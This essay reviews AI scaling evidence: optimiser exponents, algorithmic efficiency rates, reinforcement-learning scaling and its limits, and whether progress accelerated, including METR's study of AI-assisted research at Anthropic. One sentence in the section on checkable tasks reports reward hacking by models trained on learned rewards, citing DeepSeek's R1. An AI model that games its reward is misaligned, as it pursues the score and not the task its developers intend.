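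Volkova and colleagues therefore use the same exponents for every optimiser and give each one two multipliers, one for how efficiently it uses parameters and one for how efficiently it uses data. This makes predictions much more stable. But because the exponents are assumed to be the same, the law can't be used to show that optimisers don't change them. Testing that would take well-tuned runs over a wider range of sizes.

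There is also a theoretical argument that the optimiser could matter more. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a toy model in which only the last layer learns. Plain gradient descent quickly learns the strongest patterns in the data but only partly learns the weak ones, while a method that evens out the update learns more of the weak ones. On data whose patterns varied in strength about as much as those in language, the exponent for model size was 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon.

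Such a difference would change forecasts substantially if it held for language models. Halving the reducible loss takes 76 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.16, but only about 9 times as many with an exponent of 0.31. However, Ramani and Jain didn't test real language models, in which every layer learns, and they acknowledge that the advantage may weaken at scale. For now, the nearly equal exponents measured in actual models are better evidence.

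Muon can help at larger scales even without making the scaling curve steeper. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and avoided sudden spikes in loss, even though its batches, the text processed before each update, were twice as large. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more processors and finish sooner. Because the batch size also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser, but it is some evidence that Muon's benefits aren't limited to small models.

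A lower pretraining loss may also fail to produce a better finished model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that AdamW overtook Muon after fine-tuning once the models had trained on enough text. For larger models, this happened at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. These conditions matter most to commercial developers, who use large models, a lot of text and extensive post-training. Muon's saving in pretraining therefore may not reliably predict its effect on capability.

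### How much algorithms improve each year

Researchers often combine all these improvements into one yearly rate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The 22,000-fold estimate for language models comes with a doubling time of eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that this estimate may be about ten times too high, because the newest algorithms usually appear in the models with the most compute, which makes it hard to tell whether the algorithms or the compute caused the improvement. An estimate ten times lower would mean about a twofold improvement a year over eleven years.

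Ho and colleagues tried to separate them with their combined benchmark scale. They looked at families of models that one developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, and measured how much capability rose with compute alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data:

yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Here Δb is the yearly rise in capability at fixed compute, and k is the rise in capability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a gain of about sixfold a year.

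The result is very sensitive to k, because k divides the exponent. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of four models each, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 family implied a fourfold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. Their overall range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. They also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict.

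| Estimate | What it compares | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012–2023, as compute grew | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Ten benchmarks, 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on a combined benchmark scale | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

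The figure for Patel and Han assumes that their data and model gains multiply, which gives a factor of about 44 over six years. Their experiment covers only pretraining, whereas the sixfold estimate also includes gains from post-training and probably some of the gain from reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. A higher rate for finished models is therefore consistent with a lower rate for pretraining.

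Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms and data quality would account for a little over half of the progress. Because k is uncertain, the gain from better algorithms could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

Each figure in the table is an average over several years, so none of them can show whether algorithmic progress has sped up. Comparing the earlier estimates with the sixfold one doesn't show this either, because differences in method could explain the whole gap.

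## How far reinforcement learning scales

Besides improving data and optimisers, developers have put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei, quoted in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, said it became "a new focus of scaling" in 2024. Whether it can sustain a faster pace of progress depends on how much models keep improving as developers put more computing power into it.

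### A curve with a ceiling

The largest public test comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who did much of the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 processor-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

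R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, the best recipe had a B of about 2, which gives:

| Compute (multiples of C_mid) | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
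|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% | – |
| ½ | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points |

As with benchmark scores, the early rows look like acceleration even though the method stays the same.

Pretraining researchers normally fit a power law, but here it forecast poorly. In the longest training run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 processor-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours changed the prediction to 74%. The actual pass rate levelled off near 65%, and the S-curve predicted 64.5% from either starting point.

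The S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours also closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted results well up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they covered only a factor of two or three in compute, whereas Meta's forecast for Llama 3 covered a factor of almost 4,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, though scores on the AIME competition rose in a similar way.

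### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training method, and some changes to the method raise it. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. When Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by calculating the model's last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A different loss formula and larger batches also raised it. Allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

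Other changes mainly help the model approach the same ceiling sooner. For example, letting the processors that generate answers keep running while others update the model cuts idle time. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference.

Changes that raise the ceiling are hard to separate from changes that only help a model approach it faster. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached roughly the same ceiling at different speeds. Even the precision fix, which was worth nine points in the earlier test, hardly mattered for the smaller model. A developer near the ceiling can probably still gain from a larger model or longer answers, but has to pay for those too.

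### Tests since then

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves were often almost identical over the fitted range. After step 200, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while a run that included coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were much less reliable than those for mathematics. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from a run that ends before the curve bends.

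The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where experiments need little compute and a program can check every move. Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on human games, then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation as strong as 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematical text. If it holds at larger scales, better pretraining would raise the returns to reinforcement learning, and slower progress in pretraining would hold them back.

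Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the longest extrapolation in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They used small runs to forecast the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The raw game score was hard to extrapolate, so they treated each level as a contest between two trained agents and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it about four times in five. However, in part of the Craftax range the best model size shrank as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

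These agents weren't language models, and chess puzzles are very different from office work. *EdgeBench* (2026) points out that long reinforcement-learning runs are expensive, so researchers usually gather scaling evidence from narrow tasks and few environments.

### One bit per attempt

There is a more general reason to expect poor scaling. A pass-or-fail reward gives very little information, however long the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

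−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. At 90% it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

Pretraining gives feedback on every token. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, a text of 10,000 tokens carries about 28,000 bits. Most of those bits reflect wording that no model could learn to predict, but about 3,600 are reducible. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of the same length at a mathematics problem gives at most one bit of feedback. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Longer tasks make the ratio worse, because an attempt that takes a million tokens still gets a single pass or fail.

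A correctness reward supplies at most one bit per answer, which explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute, but the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful they are. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, so its correctness reward supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. That was enough to raise its AIME score fivefold. Each bit concerned whether an answer was right, while most of the information in a web page concerns names, dates and phrasing.

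Developers can also get more from each attempt. Khatri's recipe excludes problems when all the answers in a group pass or all fail, and retires problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time. Developers can also score intermediate steps, which *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. That gain is useful but tiny compared with a gap of several thousandfold.

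### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

OpenAI released two graphs with o1, one plotting AIME scores against compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other against compute spent on answering. It removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covered about a hundredfold range. Using a hundred times more compute for answering raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart shows a roughly similar slope, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase from early o1 training to o3.

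Ord then tries to convert this into pretraining terms. He cites estimates that a model needs about 1,000 times the compute when answering to match a hundredfold increase in training compute, or about one GPT generation. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as answering does, a similar jump would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That figure could easily be wrong by a large factor, because the calculation combines several rough ratios and the slope for reinforcement learning comes mostly from one mathematics competition.

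OpenAI's points fit an S-curve from 0 to 100% with a B of about 0.3, much flatter than the 2 in Khatri's experiments. With a B of 2, quadrupling the compute would take a model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. The most likely reason for the difference is that Khatri's team trained a small model on a fixed set of problems until it had little left to learn from them. OpenAI may have used a larger model and a wider range of tasks, which would give a slower rise towards a higher ceiling, but nobody outside the company can check this.

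Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with part of Ord's analysis. For tasks that a model can already solve with a longer attempt, extra compute for answering often seems cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin, and the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The precision fix is a good example of a small technical change that can do this. Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of compute, and no exchange rate between training compute and answering compute can capture that.

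### New abilities or more reliable ones

Whether reinforcement learning really adds abilities is itself disputed. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and training makes the model better at the easy one but removes its small chance on the other:

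| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and others (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than the original pretrained models on a single attempt, but that the originals solve more problems when given enough attempts. They argued that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning the pretrained model could already produce. Mingjie Liu and others (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a project called ProRL. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 processor-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

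Cheng and colleagues found that after training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually did better with one attempt at a problem and worse with 1,024, especially on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved, its score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding about 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

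They also sorted the answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original model (an average of 2.66, compared with 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used 1% of the time would have an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

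Shen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in chess, where they could measure the probability a model gave each legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The share of puzzles that the larger models solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

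Pass@k with a very large k is also a lenient test of the original model. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Xumeng Wen and others (2026) that suggests checking the reasoning as well as the answer could change the comparison. Most users can't pick one correct answer out of a thousand, so for them, a model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 50% has in practice gained a new ability.

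The dispute still matters for forecasts. If reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, the gains will run out unless pretraining supplies more of those solutions, as Shen's results suggest. If longer training regularly finds solutions that the original model would almost never produce, the limit on what models can learn this way could keep rising. The evidence so far suggests that both happen, and that training finds more new solutions on tasks where the model starts out weak.

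### Catching up with pretraining

Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget, about 4% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero and perhaps 1% for o1. Developers could therefore increase it tenfold at little cost. The table follows a developer who starts at 1% and keeps pretraining fixed:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
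|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Under a log-linear law, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same improvement but takes ten times as much compute as the last. Once reinforcement learning takes up a steady share of the total compute budget, it can't grow faster than that budget. If it had been growing a hundredfold a year, or two tenfold steps, and total compute grows fourfold a year, the yearly gain from this source would drop by 70%, from two steps to 0.6. Shen's chess experiments suggest that the slowdown would be gradual, since the best share for reinforcement learning kept rising with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

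Compute for reinforcement learning may have caught up quickly with compute for pretraining. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. He expected that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but that further scaling would no longer be cheap. Most further gains from reinforcement learning would then have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

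In early 2026, some forecasters applied the argument to METR's time horizons. They expected the doubling time to start lengthening that year and return to about seven months in 2027, with models keeping the gains from the faster years.

Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by the middle of 2026. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 about ten months later, or roughly 15 points a year, as fast as before. This is evidence against an early slowdown in AI progress as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because pretraining had started to contribute more again and developers don't publish how they divide their compute. Ord's claim about rising costs could be correct even though the slowdown others predicted from it hasn't happened.

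### The supply of checkable tasks

Compute helps little unless the model has tasks to practise on. A mathematics task needs only a question and a known answer. Training an agent to use software requires an environment, such as a working copy of an accounting program with invoices to process and a checker that inspects the finished books. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so better models need harder tasks.

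DePue writes that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. The first tasks came from online collections of mathematics and coding problems, and paid experts now create a large share of the rest. He thinks developers pay outside suppliers $7 billion a year, part of which goes towards this expert work. Mercor, a three-year-old company that hires such experts, is rumoured to have revenue of $2 billion. DePue thinks the market is moving from simple labelling towards specialised workflows and live environments, which require scarcer knowledge to build.

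Running more attempts in the same environments is a poor substitute for adding new environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* estimated separate scaling exponents for the number of environments and the number of attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent was 0.36 for environments and 0.09 for attempts, and the environment exponent was larger in all 21 settings tested. With those values, doubling the number of environments would shrink the part of the remaining error that depends on environments by the same proportion as 16 times as many attempts would shrink the part that depends on attempts. A developer can run more attempts by adding processors, but somebody has to design each new kind of environment.

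Reinforcement learning has advanced furthest where a program can check the result. DePue believes that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had the same coverage of training data and tasks. That may be true of reconciling accounts, where a program can compare totals. It is less convincing for legal advice, because two good answers can differ and a bad one may not cause trouble for years. Developers can use a learned reward in place of a program that checks answers, but reward hacking limits how long they can train on it, as DeepSeek found with R1.

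Skills learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to other work. Qwen's result on BoxNet is encouraging because the model had trained only on mathematics, but Cheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of transfer. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, on many tasks outside mathematics. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not improve everything else. Where skills don't transfer, developers have to build tasks and find a reliable way to grade them for each field, and more computing power does little to speed up that work.

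## Whether progress has accelerated, and what caused it

The argument that new training objectives made AI progress faster starts from the claim that progress sped up in 2024, at about the time developers began training reasoning models. However, the apparent speed-up could result from the choice of measure or starting date, and several other things changed in the same months.

### Eight curves and four measures

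Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public test of the claim that AI progress has accelerated. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, which means constant progress, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. One of the eight was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

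A curve with more adjustable constants almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the following six months and recorded the error. Then it added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. It also left out one model at a time to check whether a single release changed which curve ranked first. The broad conclusions held whether it included only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

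Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For any single measure, though, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of the exact shape of the acceleration.

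WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

### How fast each line rises

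An Epoch AI update with data up to September 2026 puts the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points was equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the line for other models had continued at the same slope until June 2026, the gap would have grown to about 18 points, with the faster rate contributing nearly three times as much as the initial jump.

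METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. On the larger set of tasks from January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, because METR didn't re-estimate the models from before 2023. METR also warned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was still 2.3 times the central estimate. That gap is about 1.2 doublings, or more than three months of progress even at the 89-day rate.

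Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's series, starting in October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in the ECI. A 40% acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

### The slow year after GPT-4

The apparent size of the acceleration depends a great deal on which earlier period it is compared with. The table below divides the ECI's history at some of its record-setting models. The first row uses scores from an earlier edition of the index because the current trend data start in 2023.

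| Period | Models compared | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM to GPT-4 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1 |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 (no reasoning training) | 11 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 15 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 15 |

On these figures, progress was nearly as fast before GPT-4 as it has been since 2024. The unusual period is the 13 months in between, when the best score hardly rose. Models without reasoning training also began improving faster in April 2024, five months before o1, so their average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one.

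The first row is uncertain. The margin of error for GLaM, a Google model, runs from 89 to 116, and starting from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead gives only about 7 points a year. The third row also depends on two models with uncertain scores. Still, measuring the speed-up from GPT-4's release gives a much larger number than starting two years earlier. METR's horizons partly address this problem, because the original series goes back to 2019 and a single slow year affects it less.

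### What the measures leave out

Epoch AI points out that the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up at all in work that is harder to grade. The uneven gains of DeepSeek's R1 over V3 would fit that.

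The scale itself is also a modelling choice. The distance between an easy benchmark and a hard one depends only on the S-curve that the ECI assumes and the scores of models tested on both. A different curve could stretch or compress the top of the scale. If it halved the distances between scores above about 135, reasoning models would be gaining 7 points a year and the acceleration would almost disappear.

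METR's unit, human working time, doesn't depend on that assumption, but Fithian's results suggest that horizons double too easily between 2 and 30 minutes. That can't explain the later gains, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, on METR's January figures. Nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 113 days. If correcting errors in the human times cut the later figure by 30%, to 224 minutes, the doubling time would be 144 days, still well under seven months.

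Progress on checkable tasks probably accelerated, although the rate may have less than doubled, and part of the change looks like a recovery from a slow year. There is little sign of a second acceleration across the industry since then. The last two rows of the table show the same rate.

### Four possible causes

Each of the main explanations implies something that researchers could look for:

| Cause | What should follow if it is right |
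|---|---|
| Faster growth in data or compute | Developers' training inputs grow by larger factors each year, and models without reasoning training speed up too |
| New training objectives | Each developer speeds up when it adopts them at scale, mostly on tasks with automatic checks |
| More computing power per answer | The gains shrink when models have to answer briefly |
| AI doing AI research | The speed-up comes late, grows over time and is largest at developers with the best internal models |

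Faster growth in training inputs is a poor explanation for the faster rise in ECI scores. By Ord's figures, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from computing power and threefold from better algorithms. If ECI points rise in proportion to the doublings of effective compute, going from 6 points a year to 14 would require effective compute to grow about 330-fold a year. If algorithms still contributed a factor of three, computing power would need to grow 110-fold a year. Nobody has reported anything close to that, and OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The amount of training text has not departed from its trend either. Qwen3's dataset is about as large as the trend since 2010 would predict.

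*Better* data is harder to rule out. Models without reasoning training improved quickly after April 2024, and a new objective that arrived in September can't be the reason. Patel and Han found that newer datasets saved more compute than newer training recipes, which makes data a plausible cause. But their experiments were small, and the developers of these models haven't published enough to test the idea.

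New objectives fit the evidence better than any other single cause. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, the first reasoning models appeared at about the time progress sped up, and WeirdML, which resembles the training tasks least, showed no acceleration. However, the split into two lines is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, "for simplicity". From March 2025 on, the two lines therefore compare earlier models with later ones, and any cause that took effect around then would produce the same pattern. New objectives can also explain nearly two years of faster progress only if developers kept getting further gains from them after the first jump, for instance by scaling up reinforcement learning.

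More computing power per answer is the hardest cause to separate from the new objective, because reinforcement learning taught models to use long answers well. Epoch AI says that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and visible reasoning all arrived within the same few months. In its table, GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI offers for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026, 15 points below the ordinary GPT-5.5. It was 6 points above GPT-4.5 after 14 months, a gain of about 5 points a year, which is almost exactly where the earlier, slower trend would have put it. Brief answers may therefore have hardly benefited from the acceleration. But this is one model, and Instant may be a smaller network, which could explain the gap instead.

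The last candidate, AI doing AI research, can't have caused the break of 2024. In February, METR (2026) recalled a randomised trial in which early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source programmers down. Its newer data suggested that recent models speed programmers up materially, but it no longer trusts the trial's design because some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks. The true benefit was therefore probably larger than the measured one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, and judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration. The strongest evidence for a large acceleration comes from a single company.

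### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

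The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which also considered the redacted evidence, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

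METR's result is based partly on three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic showed METR their scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a document Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

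Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But no Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and including those two months cuts the ratio to 1.4. These scores also show that Anthropic sped up, but the size of the speed-up is about as uncertain as it is in METR's data.

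METR repeats two of the objections to Epoch AI's measures. It says that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it adds that progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more of the research.

### How much of it was AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, and everything else would account for the remaining 0.2. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster at Anthropic, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mostly by assisting researchers and made few contributions entirely by itself.

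The employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticized such surveys in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, where METR (2026) objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate this kind of benefit accurately.

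A second indicator is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding assistants must still have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier found even a fourfold benefit very unlikely. It defined a fourfold benefit as AI helping as much as if every employee did all their work, including meetings, four times as fast.

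AI can make individual researchers much more productive while accelerating overall progress only modestly. Suppose that half of a research project consists of work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it finishes only 1.8 times as fast. Part of the progress also doesn't depend on researchers. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and data supplied 0.30 of the 0.55 units that leading models gained each year, and computing power supplied the other 0.25. If those proportions hold for Anthropic, and computing power's contribution stays the same, algorithms and data would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

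### A late arrival of reasoning training

Within days of METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this reading, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor of about two. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and growth in the industry's record score did not accelerate twice. If reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later could explain its own.

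The scores in Epoch AI's table largely support this account of the timing. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the last GPT-4o before o1, and has risen by about 16 points a year since. Anthropic's, however, rose by 12 to 14 points a year both before and after October 2024. OpenAI's scores also show little sign of a second acceleration, since they rose by about 15 points a year until GPT-5 and by 16 or 17 a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro. If AI assistance were the main cause, we might expect a larger rise at OpenAI, because its researchers have strong coding assistants too. OpenAI's unreleased models could show a different trend, as Anthropic's did.

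Nostalgebraist's account also has a problem, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor of four months earlier. The late change would therefore have to be much heavier use of the new objective rather than the objective itself, and outsiders have no figures for how Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning changed. METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 is compatible with this. The two accounts also predict different future trends. After a delayed one-off change, Anthropic's scores should stay on a new straight line, while research that AI keeps speeding up should make the line bend upwards again.

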